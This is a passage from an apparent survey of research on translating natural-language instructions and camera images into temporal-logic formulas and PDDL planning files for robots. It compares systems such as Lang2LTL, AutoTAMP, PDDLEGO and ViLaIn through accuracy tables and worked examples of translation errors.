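3. The system replaces the phrases with letters, which gives "Go to A, but only after visiting B".
4. A small language model, T5, translates this sentence into `F A & (!A U B)`.
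5. The system puts the landmarks back: `F walmart & (!walmart U chase)`.

The model in step 4 does not receive place names, so it cannot confuse two banks. The matching program in step 2 does not affect the order of the visits. If the robot goes to the wrong store after the right bank, the fault lies in the grounding, but if it goes to the right places in the wrong order, the fault is probably in the logic.

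The researchers also swapped the letters around to turn 1,156 collected commands into 49,655 training sentences. A new city requires only a new map database, not retraining.

Later studies also score these abilities separately. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) scores finding the phrases, translating the sentence, matching statements to conditions in the world, and checking paths against the formula.

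### New cities and new kinds of sentence

Liu, Yang and colleagues tested the system on 2,100 commands about landmarks in 21 cities, and on two collections of commands from earlier research.

| Test | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Finding the phrases | 98.0 |
| Matching phrases to landmarks | 98.2 |
| Whole system, 21 unseen cities | 81.8 |
| Whole system, earlier indoor commands | 78.3 |
| Whole system, earlier city commands | 49.4 |

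Most of the failures in the 21 cities were errors in the logic, and the first two steps explain only a small part of them. If the steps fail independently, the translation in step 4 must have been right about 85% of the time to give 81.8% overall. If the 98.2% applies to single phrases and a typical command has nearly four, the accuracy of step 4 is closer to 90%.

The cities were new, but the sentences came from the same collection as the training data, so the researchers also tested step 4 on formulas missing from the training data. Accuracy fell when a familiar type of instruction had a new form, such as a different number of places, and fell further when the whole type was new. The models with special training, including T5, lost the most accuracy. Only GPT-3 and GPT-4, which had examples in the prompt instead of special training, got meaningful results on new types, mainly when the formulas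 were short or shared parts with familiar types.

The same weakness appeared when a four-legged robot followed commands in two buildings. Lang2LTL translated 52 of the 58 listed commands correctly. It could translate "at least five times" but not "at least six times". Twelve of the 52 commands were impossible to carry out, such as going to the counter without ever visiting the counter, and the planner correctly rejected them. A competing method, in which a language model writes Python code to control the robot, produced acceptable behaviour for 23 of the 52.

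*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later tested Lang2LTL on delivery tasks. Lang2LTL got 54% right with its original examples and 83% after the researchers added their own.

Some grounding errors also remain. If a city has two Starbucks branches with the same description, Lang2LTL picks one at random, and the resulting formula doesn't show that there was a choice. The system also requires a map with the landmarks already labelled and a robot that can detect when it has reached one.

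### AutoTAMP: deadlines and two checks

LTL represents time as a sequence of steps, without measuring how long they take. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time limits, so `F[0,10] kitchen` means that the robot reaches the kitchen within 10 time units. *AutoTAMP* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues, 2023) uses STL for robots that have to plan the order of their tasks and their movements together. A planner turns the formula into a route with a time for each point, accounting for walls and the robot's top speed.

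The language model translates the instruction into a formula, which then goes through two checks. In the first, a simple program looks for syntax errors and returns them to the model, up to five times. In the second, the planner solves the task, and the model compares the resulting list of places and times with the original instruction. If they don't match, the model revises the formula, up to three times.

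The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-4 solved. The last column gives the result for the best version of the method in which GPT-4 chose the order of the subtasks itself.

| Scenario | No checks | Syntax check | Both checks | GPT-4 orders the subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, no strict deadline | 43.5 | 59.5 | 82.5 | 92.0 |
| House, strict deadline | 42.0 | 59.0 | 82.0 | 49.0 |
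| Keys and locked doors | 42.7 | 70.0 | 87.7 | 0.0 |
| Cooking team | 85.0 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 17.0 |
| Rovers sending observations | 46.0 | 67.0 | 79.0 | 0.0 |
| Team passing a narrow gap | 95.0 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 47.0 |

On average, the syntax check added about 15 percentage points and the meaning check another 14. With GPT-3, the gains were about 25 and 14. The syntax check helped the stronger model less than it helped GPT-3, but the meaning check, which compares the plan with the instruction, helped both about equally. Laule and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2026, when a model found missing constraints more reliably in a concrete plan than in a set of rules.

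Translation was a disadvantage in the house without a strict deadline, where any order of rooms was physically possible and mistranslation was the main risk. It helped when time or geometry mattered. But four of the six scenarios each used 20 paraphrases of a single set of instructions, so the results cover few kinds of sentence.

The meaning check also examines only one path. If the shortest route passes the bank first, both formulas for "then" can produce it, so the path gives the model no basis for rejecting the looser one. This is harmless if the robot carries out the instruction only once, but if it reuses the formula on another map, the formula may produce a wrong path.

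### How well current models translate

*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on a benchmark of 897 distinct LTL formulas. A program generated the formulas at random and wrote them out in English, with letters or numbers in place of real events. Language models then paraphrased the English sentences. A translation counted as correct if exactly the same paths satisfied it and the original formula. With a few examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 69% correctly and GPT-5.5 67%.

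Accuracy fell as formulas became more deeply nested and needed larger automata. Once the researchers accounted for nesting and automaton size, the length of the English sentence made little difference, whereas the length of the description did matter in the 100-block Blocksworld tests.

These scores probably understate how well the models would handle ordinary requests. Some of the formulas nest temporal operators nine levels deep, which is more than anyone would use when instructing a robot. The paraphrases were also unreliable. After the researchers rewrote 29% of them by hand, average accuracy rose by about 10 points.

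Naming real places made translation harder. When the statements referred to coloured regions on a robot's map, Opus 4.7's accuracy was 48%. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) found that general-purpose models failed mainly by using names that weren't in the context they were given. Even with five examples, GPT-4o got 15% of that paper's requirements right.

*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2, even with 20 examples in the prompt, made errors on 48% of STL instructions and 50% to 65% of LTL instructions, depending on difficulty. A much smaller, specially trained model had an error rate of about 2%. That gap suggests that many of GPT-5.2's errors came from the benchmark's conventions, as with the types in Planetarium. The benchmark also pairs 114 of its instructions with conflicting reference formulas.

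In one of the supposed errors, p had to lead to q, and "this scenario" had to hold from time 3 to time 12. GPT-5.2 and the reference attached the time limit to different parts of the sentence:

```
GPT-5.2:     G[3,12] (p -> q)
Reference:   G (p -> G[3,12] q)
```

Both formulas are defensible readings. The first applies the rule only between times 3 and 12. The second applies it at all times and requires q from 3 to 12 time units after each occurrence of p.

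Other errors are plain mistakes. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) describes an aerospace requirement in which "unless" meant that a rule holds until something happens, but GPT-4o translated it as "not". In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), models translated most requirements almost perfectly but repeatedly failed on a few. One of these allowed the person who started a call to talk, while everyone else could only listen. The models often wrote a rule for the speaker and left out the listeners, or the reverse.

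A misplaced parenthesis can be just as serious. Sundarsingh and colleagues asked for a robot to go to a monument, take a picture and stay there:

```
Wrong:   F (monument & photo) & G monument
Right:   F (monument & photo & G monument)
```

The wrong formula requires the robot to be at the monument from the first step. If the robot starts anywhere else, the planner finds no plan, so this error is usually visible.

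### Deciding when to ask

A translator that could recognise its own doubtful formulas would need a person only for those. Sundarsingh and colleagues' system builds a formula one symbol at a time, where a symbol is an operator or a basic statement:

1. GPT-4o answers the same question, "what comes next?", ten times. The share of answers that agree serves as a measure of confidence.
2. The system keeps every answer whose share reaches a threshold. If only one remains, it goes into the formula.
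3. If several remain, a second model, DeepSeek v3, goes through the same process, and the system keeps the answers that both models support.
4. If there is still more than one, the user chooses. If the right answer isn't among them, the user stops the translation.

The researchers set the threshold using a method called conformal prediction. For each of 200 tasks with known formulas, they recorded the lowest share that the right answer received at any step from either model. For a target of 99%, they set the threshold low enough that the right answers would have met it at every step in at least 199 of the 200 tasks. New tasks of the same kind should then succeed at least 99% of the time on average, if users choose correctly.

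In tests, 99.2% of the formulas were right, and the user had to help with 4% of them. Without the second model, the user had to help with 36.5%. Only 87.4% were right when GPT-4o's most frequent answer was always used without any help.

The guarantee doesn't extend to unfamiliar kinds of task. On communication, conversation and exploration tasks, the system reached 84.5% against a target of 99%, and requested help with only 6% of the formulas. Most of the errors occurred because the right answer was missing from the options.

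The guarantee also doesn't settle what an ambiguous sentence means. In one task, the robot had to avoid a region until it reached a certain street "while delivering" an item. This could mean that the delivery could start at any time, or only after the robot reached the street. The researchers chose the first reading and counted the second as wrong, so a user who meant the second could get a confident mistranslation.

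Wang and colleagues evaluate the finished formula instead. Their system translates the instruction five times and measures how many of the formulas are equivalent. It also uses one model to translate the formula back into English and another to compare that translation with the original instruction. The system combines the two scores and withholds the formula if the combined score is too poor.

Agreement alone is weak evidence, since 37.5% of the STL translations that GPT-5.2 repeated consistently were wrong. The researchers allowed the system to accept wrong formulas for at most 10% of all instructions. Under that limit, the system used both scores and accepted 35% of the STL formulas. Because the limit is a share of all instructions, up to 29% of the accepted formulas could be wrong (10 divided by 35). The system accepted no LTL formulas under the same limit.

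Other systems involve the user in every translation. Bayat and colleagues use fixed rules to translate each formula back into English, then ask the user to confirm it before planning starts. Every robot controller their software built satisfied its formula, so the user's confirmation is the last chance to catch a wrong translation. They have not yet measured how often users notice such errors.

*ClarifySTL* (2026) proposes an agent that clarifies the requirements with the user before translating them. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) keeps several readings of a sentence such as "reach B or reach C while avoiding A", where "while avoiding A" may apply to both destinations or only to C. In the paper's test, ChatGPT was asked to list the readings of five such sentences, and 11 of the 14 formulas it returned were valid readings.

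A user may find it hard to choose between readings in English, because translating the formulas back can hide the difference. The looser formula for "go to the bank, then the pharmacy" comes back as something like "eventually the bank, and after that eventually the pharmacy", which a user who meant the stricter one would probably accept. It is clearer to ask about a specific path, such as whether the robot may go to the pharmacy, then the bank, then the pharmacy again. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) develops a general method for learning temporal formulas by asking questions that distinguish between the candidates.

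## Building the description from text observations as they arrive

In the cases so far, someone could describe the whole starting situation before planning began. A robot entering an unfamiliar building has no such description and must explore to find out what is there. Researchers study this problem with text games, in which an agent types commands and the game replies with a description of the agent's current room. The agent has to update its problem file after each reply.

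In Coin Collector, for example, the agent must find a coin in one of 11 rooms. The first observation describes only the starting room and its exits, so the problem file doesn't include the coin's location. The planner can't plan for the coin until the agent has explored, and exploring also requires a plan.

### Planning as far as the next door

Zhang, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *PDDLEGO*, solve this by giving the planner a nearer goal. An expert writes the domain file and a list of goals in order of preference. For Coin Collector, the list is to pick up the coin or, failing that, to enter an unvisited room. The system then works in a loop:

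1. The language model reads the game's reply and writes a problem file. If there is a closed door, the file includes a placeholder, such as `loc1`, for the room behind it.
2. The planner tries the final goal. If it finds no plan, it tries the next goal on the list.
3. The agent carries out the plan, and the game describes what the agent finds.
4. The model updates the file. It replaces the placeholder with the room's real name, marks the room as visited and changes the agent's location.
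5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the agent reaches the final goal or runs out of steps.

The researchers had the model either rewrite the whole problem file or list only the lines to add, replace and delete, in which case ordinary code applied those changes. They also had the same model choose each action directly, without PDDL. In the second game, Cooking World, the agent must find ingredients and prepare them according to a recipe. The table gives the percentage of 50 games that GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, completed in each setting.

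| Game | Choosing actions directly | Rewriting the file | Editing the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Collector, 11 rooms | 94 | 58 | 78 |
| Cooking World, 2 rooms | 4 | 94 | 98 |
| Cooking World, 5 rooms | 0 | 16 | 46 |

Direct choice worked better in Coin Collector, which has only two kinds of action. Cooking World has many more, and one wrong step, such as frying an ingredient that the recipe says to grill, loses the game. Ordinary code also helped the PDDL methods there by picking up every ingredient the agent found. The direct method did not reason step by step before acting.

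In the Coin Collector games that each method won, the agent took an average of 7.8 steps with file editing and 13.6 with direct choice. About half of the difference comes from rejected commands, such as walking through a closed door, which averaged 0.2 per game with file editing and 3.3 with direct choice. But file editing won fewer games, and if those were easier, the comparison overstates its advantage. The PDDL methods were also about five times slower.

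Many failures in Coin Collector happened when a new door led back to a room the agent had already visited. The file then has two names for that room, the placeholder and the real name, and the planner treats them as separate rooms until the model merges them.

### A door on the wrong side

A small example shows how an early mistake can spoil a later plan. Suppose the agent starts in a kitchen with an open passage to the north and a closed door to the east. The game describes each room only on the first visit. The model gets everything right except the side the door is on:

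```
(:init (at kitchen)
       (connected kitchen corridor north)
       (door-closed kitchen room1 west))   ; should be east
(:goal (at corridor))
```

The domain file is correct. Moving requires a connection, and opening a door creates one.

| Observation | Next goal | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Kitchen, with the corridor to the north and a closed door to the east | corridor | move north | works |
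| 2. Corridor, with the kitchen to the south | `room1` | move south, open door to west, move west | the second action fails |
| 3. "Nothing happens." | | | |

The first plan doesn't use the door, so the wrong fact doesn't affect it. The second plan fails even though the model translated the second observation correctly.

The planner uses only actions whose preconditions hold according to the files, so the rejected action shows that the files are wrong somewhere. How much more the agent can infer depends on the game's message.

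| Possible fault | Could explain "Nothing happens" | Could explain "There is no door to the west" |
|---|---|---|
| The door is on another side | yes | yes |
| The agent is not in the kitchen | yes | yes |
| Opening the door takes a key, which the rule omits | yes | no |
| The goal names the wrong room | no | no |

A wrong goal can't explain the rejection, because the game would have rejected the action whatever the agent's goal was. If the goal is wrong, the game usually accepts the plan's actions, but they bring the agent no closer to the coin.

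Even the clearer message doesn't include the door's direction. If the model only deletes the false fact, the planner finds no route to `room1`, although the agent is in the same room as the unopened door. To recover the direction, the model has to reread the first observation or have the agent look around again. In PDDLEGO, the model can't reread it because the prompt contains only the latest observation and the problem file.

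If there had been a second door on the west side of the kitchen, the action would have succeeded. The agent would have walked into a different room, and the map would have been wrong with no error message to show it.

### When the model also writes the rules

A failed action is harder to interpret when the rules for actions might be wrong as well as the problem description. In *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments*, Gong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave the model only the names and parameters of the actions and had it write both the domain file and the problem file. Their system, PDDLEGO+, has two correction loops. If the planner finds no plan, the system sends the planner's error message back to the model. If the game rejects an action, the system undoes the plan's earlier actions and sends the model the game's message. The model gets up to five retries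 per error.

In one run, o3-mini was in a backyard with the driveway to the south and no door between them. It recorded a closed door there, and the game replied, "No door to open." The model had to correct more than that fact, because its rule for moving required an open door and its domain file could not describe a passage without one. It added predicates for the presence and absence of a door, revised both files and reached the driveway. The faulty rule had worked in the first room because both exits had doors.

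The table gives the percentage of 100 games that each model won. ALFWorld is a household game in which the agent must find objects and then, for example, heat, clean or slice them. The middle column shows results for an earlier version of the method that writes both files but doesn't correct errors.

| Game and model | Choosing actions directly | Both files, no correction | PDDLEGO+ |
|---|---|---|---|
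| Coin Collector, o3-mini | 52 | 49 | 86 |
| Coin Collector, GPT-4.1 | 94 | 12 | 48 |
| Coin Collector, DeepSeek-R1 | 55 | 5 | 41 |
| ALFWorld, o3-mini | 5 | 3 | 38 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-4.1 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 4 | 19 |

Correction helped every model, but GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 still did better in Coin Collector when they chose actions directly. With o3-mini, PDDLEGO+ won 85% to 90% of the games whether there were 3 rooms or 11.

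The system also relied on help that a robot might not have. The games' messages were often as vague as "Nothing happens", so the researchers wrote more specific ones by hand. The prompt included templates for exploration goals. When the prompt gave only an informal outline of what to do, o3-mini's success rate in ALFWorld fell from 38% to 7%. PDDLEGO+ also has to undo failed plans, which is often impossible for a physical robot, as with exploration walks.

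An agent could win a game with faulty rules. Of ten domain files from successful Coin Collector runs, seven had a faulty action. Five omitted the agent's location from the rule for opening doors, and two allowed the agent to move without checking for a closed door. When the researchers reused the files in new games, the agent succeeded 67% of the time with the three complete files and 40% with the seven faulty ones.

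Gong and colleagues also examined 27 errors that o3-mini had failed to correct in ALFWorld. Roughly a third were syntax or typing errors, and another third were wrong preconditions or effects. The rest were in the problem file. For example, the model included a wine bottle that the agent had never seen, and dropped a room when it rewrote the file. When an action fails, *PSALM-V* (2025), a system for visual environments, first checks whether the problem file caused the failure.

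### Unseen is not the same as false

PDDL treats any fact missing from the initial state as false, even if the agent hasn't looked yet. *Open-World Reasoning for Service Robots* (Jiang, Walker and colleagues, 2019) explains why this closed-world assumption misleads a household robot. If someone asks for an apple from the kitchen and the robot hasn't seen one yet, the planner reports that the task is impossible because the initial state contains no apple.

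The assumption can also make the planner too optimistic, as in the earlier locked-door example. Zhang and colleagues' Coin Collector rules carry the same risk with closed doors.

One remedy is to give the planner an imaginary object to look for. *Integrating a Closed World Planner with an Open World Robot* (Talamadupula, Benton and colleagues, 2010) does this for a search-and-rescue robot. When the robot detects a doorway, the system adds a room and an imaginary injured person inside it to the description, which gives the planner a reason to send the robot in. After the search, the system marks the room as searched and removes the imaginary person. It is then reasonable to assume that the robot found everyone in the room.

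Jiang, Walker and colleagues use a similar imaginary object for the missing apple, together with special actions for looking. The planner assumes that looking on the counter will reveal the apple. If it does, the system makes a new plan with the real apple. If not, the system uses a set of rules to identify the wrong assumption, so the robot can tell the user.

Language models can suggest where to look. *Dynamic Planning with a LLM* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2023) describes a system that keeps observed facts separate from guesses. The system has GPT-3.5 Turbo guess the missing locations three times, makes a plan for each version, and takes the next action from the shortest plan. With an expert's domain file, it solved 96% of ALFWorld tasks, taking an average of 13.2 actions. With random guesses, it also solved 96% but took an average of 15.0 actions. The system succeeded mainly because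 it checked its guesses, while the language model's common sense only reduced the searching.

Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *MemPlan*, turn guesses into costs. A small language model, trained beforehand, translates each observation into facts, and ordinary code builds a new problem file at every step. The file includes placeholders for objects the agent hasn't found and actions for checking where they might be. Another program scores how relevant each possible location is, from 0 to 1, and the score sets the cost of checking it:

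cost = 1 + 10 × max(0, 0.5 − relevance)

Checking a location has an action cost of 1 if its relevance is 0.5 or more and 4 if its relevance is 0.2, so the planner tends to try the more likely locations first. If a search finds nothing, the system rules out that location for the rest of the game.

In ALFWorld, MemPlan solved all 134 tasks in an average of 6.9 steps, while GPT-5.1, choosing actions directly, solved 98.5% in 10.9 steps. The researchers also ran PDDLEGO+ on these tasks, and it solved 94.8% with its detailed error messages and 92.5% with ordinary ones. In 2025 it had solved only 38%, but on a different set of tasks.

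In a separate test on seven text games, removing the placeholders cut MemPlan's average score from 1.00 to 0.27, because the planner had no way to refer to objects the agent hadn't found. Without its memory of failed searches, MemPlan scored 0.64 and repeated an average of 12 checks per game. But if the system misreads a reply and rules out the right location, that memory keeps it from ever trying the location again.

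A different approach keeps probabilities outside the planner's list of true and false facts. In *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a separate program tracks how likely each hidden state is, and the language model only chooses actions.

### How far to plan on a guess

An agent that guesses facts it hasn't observed can plan all the way to its goal, but the plan fails if a guess is wrong. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off. It compared cautious agents, which use only observed facts and plan as far as the next subgoal, with bold agents, which fill in every missing fact and plan to the end. Both kinds of agent either write the plan directly or write both PDDL files.

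In their version of Coin Collector, the agent is told which of nine rooms holds the coin but not how the rooms connect. Some of the bold agents also received ten statistics about the maps. For example, room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86% of them. The table averages the results of DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B on 100 problems each.

| Agent | Solved (%) | Failed attempts per problem | Model calls per problem |
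|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, cautious | 100 | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Direct, bold | 99 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Direct, bold with statistics | 100 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| PDDL, cautious | 92 | 0.7 | 5.1 |
| PDDL, bold | 91 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| PDDL, bold with statistics | 90 | 2.1 | 3.3 |

Without statistics, guessing saved less than one model call per problem and added more than two failed attempts. With statistics, the bold agents needed about 40% fewer calls than the cautious ones, but still failed more often. Guessing therefore makes sense if the agent has good information and mistakes are easy to undo.

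The models treated the statistics almost as facts. This is especially risky in PDDL because a basic problem file can't express a probability such as "86% of the time", so a guess looks the same as an observation once the model has written it down. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes put back a connection it had already found to be absent. The researchers calculated the statistics from the same maps they used for testing, so the experiment doesn't show how much inaccurate statistics would hurt the results.

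Wrong guesses also tended to show up late, as the misplaced door did. In 809 of the bold agents' planning rounds (20%), a move led to a different room from the one in the plan. The game accepted the move because it checked only the direction, but a later action in the same plan failed in all but 4 of these rounds.

Cautious agents can still write a wrong description. When DeepSeek-Flash wrote cautious PDDL, 96% of its failures occurred because it had not updated the agent's location.

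The models did much worse with PDDL in the researchers' version of ALFWorld. DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B solved at least 98% of the tasks by planning directly. With PDDL, DeepSeek-Flash solved 63% when cautious and 75% when bold, and Qwen3.8-27B solved 30% and 26%. These models had to write the domain file, whereas MemPlan started from an existing one and left the problem file to ordinary code. The two studies used different tasks, but the gap suggests that the difficulty lies more in writing and maintaining the files than in exploring an unfamiliar place.

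## From camera images to symbolic facts

A text game's replies name the rooms and objects they describe, but a camera image contains only pixels. A robot has to work out from those pixels whether facts such as `(on cup table)` or `(holding cup)` are true. Researchers use vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, to do this.

Suppose a robot has a photo of a table with a tray, a blue cup and a white cup. The instruction is "Put the blue cup on the tray." Writing the problem file takes five steps:

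1. A detector finds the objects and draws a box around each one.
2. The system names them, for example `cup1` for the blue cup and `cup2` for the white one. Each name has to stay with the same object in every photo and throughout the task.
3. A model judges which predicates are true of which objects, such as `(on cup1 table1)` and `(clear tray1)`.
4. The system writes the true facts into the initial state. The planner treats all other facts as false, including any that the camera couldn't capture.
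5. A model links "the blue cup" to `cup1` and writes the goal `(on cup1 tray1)`.

The last step resembles matching place names to landmarks, except that the list of possible matches comes from the first two steps and may itself be wrong. Errors at different steps have different results:

| Error | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The detector misses the tray | the goal names an undeclared object, and the parser reports it |
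| Two photos of one cup produce two names | the file includes a cup that doesn't exist |
| The model leaves out `(clear tray1)` | no plan |
| The model adds `(clear tray1)` although a bowl is on the tray | a plan that fails when the robot puts the cup down |
| The model links "the blue cup" to `cup2` | the robot moves the white cup |

### ViLaIn: three modules for one problem file

Shirai, Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Interpreter for Robot Task Planning*, built ViLaIn, which turns one image and one instruction into a problem file. People supply the domain file, a list of objects to look for, and three worked examples from the same domain. Three modules then write the three parts of the file:

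1. For the objects, a detector called Grounding DINO searches the image for whatever a text query describes. Plain names missed several objects, so the researchers made the queries more specific, with "kitchen knife" instead of "knife".
2. For the initial state, a captioning model, BLIP-2, describes the contents of each box. GPT-4 then writes the facts from the captions and the boxes' coordinates.
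3. For the goal, GPT-4 uses the instruction, the objects and the initial state.

GPT-4 did not receive the image itself, so it had to infer that one block was on another from the positions of two boxes.

The researchers tested ViLaIn on ten tasks in each of three domains and generated ten files per task. In Cooking, two robot arms slice vegetables and put them in a bowl. Blocksworld has seven coloured blocks. Hanoi is a puzzle about moving disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The table gives percentages, and "found" means the generated file contains the item from the reference file.

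| Domain | Parseable | Solvable | Objects found | Initial facts found | Goal facts found | Files with everything found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 99 | 99 | 100 | 93 | 93 | 71 |
| Blocksworld | 99 | 94 | 98 | 79 | 89 | 36 |
| Hanoi | 100 | 58 | 89 | 46 | 33 | 12 |

Finding the objects was the easiest part in every domain. In Blocksworld, the weakest part was the initial state, with 21% of its facts missing. In Hanoi, the weakest part was the goal, but the cause was probably still visual. The Hanoi instruction is the same in every task and specifies only that larger disks go below smaller ones, so GPT-4 had to infer the goal from the disks that the earlier modules listed.

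A single wrong object can also make several facts wrong. If the detector reports a green block that isn't there, `(on red_block blue_block)` may be replaced by two false facts, `(on red_block green_block)` and `(on green_block blue_block)`.

At least 58% of the Blocksworld files had a plan even though an object or fact was missing (94 minus 36). Some of these omissions may be harmless, such as a goal fact that the other goal facts imply. Others are not. In some files, GPT-4 turned a stack upside down:

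```
; in the photo                 ; in the file
(on blue_block red_block)      (on green_block red_block)
(on red_block green_block)     (on red_block blue_block)
```

The reversed stack is possible, so neither the parser nor the planner would reject it. The scores also don't account for false facts that a file adds, so the share of fully correct files may be below 36%.

### What the planner's errors can correct

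If planning fails, ViLaIn sends the planner's error message back to GPT-4, which explains the likely cause and then rewrites the file. It does this up to twice. The effect in Cooking was large:

| Correction | Parseable (%) | Solvable (%) | Everything found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 18 | 9 |
| One round, no explanation | 97 | 85 | 59 |
| One round | 99 | 94 | 68 |
| Two rounds | 99 | 99 | 71 |

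Many first drafts contradicted themselves, for example by putting a cucumber on the counter without listing a cucumber among the objects. An error message identifies that kind of mistake well but contains no information about the photo, and ViLaIn asks for a correction only when there is no plan. As a result, the share of files that had a plan but lacked something from the reference rose from at most 18% to at least 28%.

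Solvability was misleading in another comparison. When GPT-4 wrote the whole file at once instead of in parts, the share of solvable Blocksworld files rose from 94% to 99%, but the share with everything found fell from 36% to 13%.

### Newer models and real photographs

*Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-235B, which take the images directly. One of its benchmarks has 102 tasks with real blocks, each with four photos from a camera on a robot arm. Some photos are blurred or have blocks partly out of view. Another benchmark has 150 simulated household tasks with about four to six images each.

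Every file was parseable. Qwen's initial states were clearly less accurate than its objects or goals, while GPT-5.2's were at least as accurate as its goals. Relations between objects are therefore the main weakness of Qwen, the weaker model, and this weakness is largely absent in GPT-5.2.

Both models left out true facts more often than they added false ones. A common mistake with a single block on the table was to write `(clear x)` or `(ontable x)` but not both. An omission like this usually leaves the planner unable to find a plan, so the error is at least visible. But in the three-block task, one extra `(clear B)` produced a plan that no robot could carry out, so He and colleagues are too optimistic in suggesting that extra facts may merely lead to an inefficient plan.

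Writing a caption before the file helped Qwen but not GPT-5.2. Having the models label every possible fact as true or false brought no advantage. One reason may be that seven blocks give 71 possible facts with the five predicates used earlier, and each is another chance to make a mistake.

*UniPlan* (Ye, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) instead reduced the number of judgements. The robot has a map of a large indoor space, with photos attached to 31 pieces of furniture. GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode off, receives only the photos relevant to the instruction and writes the objects, their states and the goal. Ordinary code adds the robot's position, the state of its hands, the routes and the doors.

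UniPlan succeeded in about 84% of runs on 50 tasks, in tests that assumed the robot carried out every action perfectly. When GPT-5.2 had to write the map facts as well, success fell to 31% in the versions with closed doors. Replacing the photos with prewritten text descriptions reduced the average to 72.5%, because such descriptions often leave out details a task needs, like whether a container is empty.

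| Cause of failure | Share of all runs (%) |
|---|---|
| Wrong or missing states for objects it had identified | 7.5 |
| Missed objects or misjudged relations | 3.7 |
| Failed to select the right places on the map | 3.1 |
| Misunderstood the instruction | 2.0 |

Understanding the request was the smallest problem here, and judging the condition of objects was the largest.

### Learning the rules from demonstrations

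In all of these systems, the domain file exists before the robot receives its task. *Simulation to Rules* says that vision-language models write problem files satisfactorily but domain files poorly. A photo shows one moment, but a domain file's rules describe what changes, so some researchers extract rules from recordings of actions.

Ye, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *UniDomain*, used 12,393 videos of robots handling objects. Each video goes through four steps:

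1. A program picks out frames where a measure of the picture's overall brightness reaches a high or low point.
2. For each pair of neighbouring frames, a vision-language model names the action and writes its preconditions and effects. A language model then tidies up the resulting file.
3. A language model writes five test problems, and a planner has to solve at least three.
4. A language model reads one of the plans and looks for implausible steps, such as stacking an object on itself.

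The system revises a failing file up to five times and discards it if it still fails. The videos produced 3,137 actions and 2,875 predicates, but different files often used different names for the same condition, like `opened` and `door-open` in the earlier example. The system therefore selects the files relevant to a group of tasks and merges them in pairs, and a language model confirms which names mean the same thing.

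The researchers merged 40 files into one with 61 actions. With the merged file, the system solved 85% of 100 new tasks, compared with 19% when the planner used only the closest file for each task. These tests assumed that the robot could observe everything, and a person operated it so that clumsy movements wouldn't affect the results.

A video of a successful action shows which facts were true at the time, but not which of them the action required. If a robot lifts a cup from a bare table, the recording doesn't show whether it could have lifted the cup with a plate on top. UniDomain has to rely on the models' common sense to decide this. Direct evidence of a missing precondition comes from an action that fails, as with the repair programs described earlier.

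### Two cubes within reach

*Automated Generation of Robotic Planning Domains from Observations* (Diehl, Paxton and Ramirez-Amaro, 2021) gives an example of a rule that demonstrations left incomplete. Three people each stacked cubes in virtual reality four times. A program divided their movements into actions such as Reach, Take and Stack, and recorded which facts changed.

Reaching for a cube made it `graspable`. But the learned action did not make any other cube stop being `graspable`, so the planner could reach for two cubes in a row:

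| Action | `graspable` according to the planner | Cube actually within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Reach for green | green | green |
| Reach for yellow | green, yellow | yellow |
| Take green | – | the action fails |

The error came from the translation into true-or-false facts. If the program had stored one value for the cube within reach, "yellow" would have replaced "green". PDDL has a separate fact for each cube, and the fact for the green cube stays true until an action deletes it. Nobody in the demonstrations reached for two cubes in a row, so the recordings contained no example of that deletion.

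Of 60 plans based on single demonstrations, 8 could not be carried out for this reason. The researchers fixed all 8 by adding by hand the rule that only one object is graspable at a time, so that reaching for a cube cancels `graspable` for all the others.

### A cup half on a tray

Diehl and colleagues had exact positions from the virtual reality software, so they avoided the problem of recognising objects in images. They still had to decide where each predicate starts to be true:

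| Predicate | True when |
|---|---|
| `graspable` | the object is less than 10 cm from the hand |
| `actedOn` | the hand is moving towards an object less than 16 cm away |
| `handMove` | the hand is moving faster than 10 cm per second |
| `onTop` | two objects touch and one is higher |

These limits affected the rules the program learned. The program recorded a Take action only if the hand was still, so it missed one when a participant picked up a cube without pausing. It attributed the change in what the hand was holding to the next action. Across the 12 demonstrations, the program found 30 versions of just five actions.

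A limit also lets small measurement errors change the symbolic facts. Suppose a cube is 9.5 cm from the hand and a camera's distance estimates have a standard deviation of 1 cm. About 31% of the estimates will exceed 10 cm and make `graspable` false, although nothing has moved. The limits can also conflict with the rules. Two cubes 5 cm apart can both be within 10 cm of the hand, but the repaired Reach action allows only one to be graspable.

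If a cup is half on a tray, the two touch and the cup is higher, so `onTop` is true. This is good enough if the robot only has to find the cup. If it has to carry the tray across the room, the planner will treat the cup as safely loaded, and the cup may fall. No single limit for `onTop` suits both tasks. An expert could add another predicate, such as `stable-on`, but then the vision model has to judge stability from a photo, and some of those cases will be doubtful too.

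Some systems keep a probability for each fact instead, and may have the robot look again from another angle before it acts.

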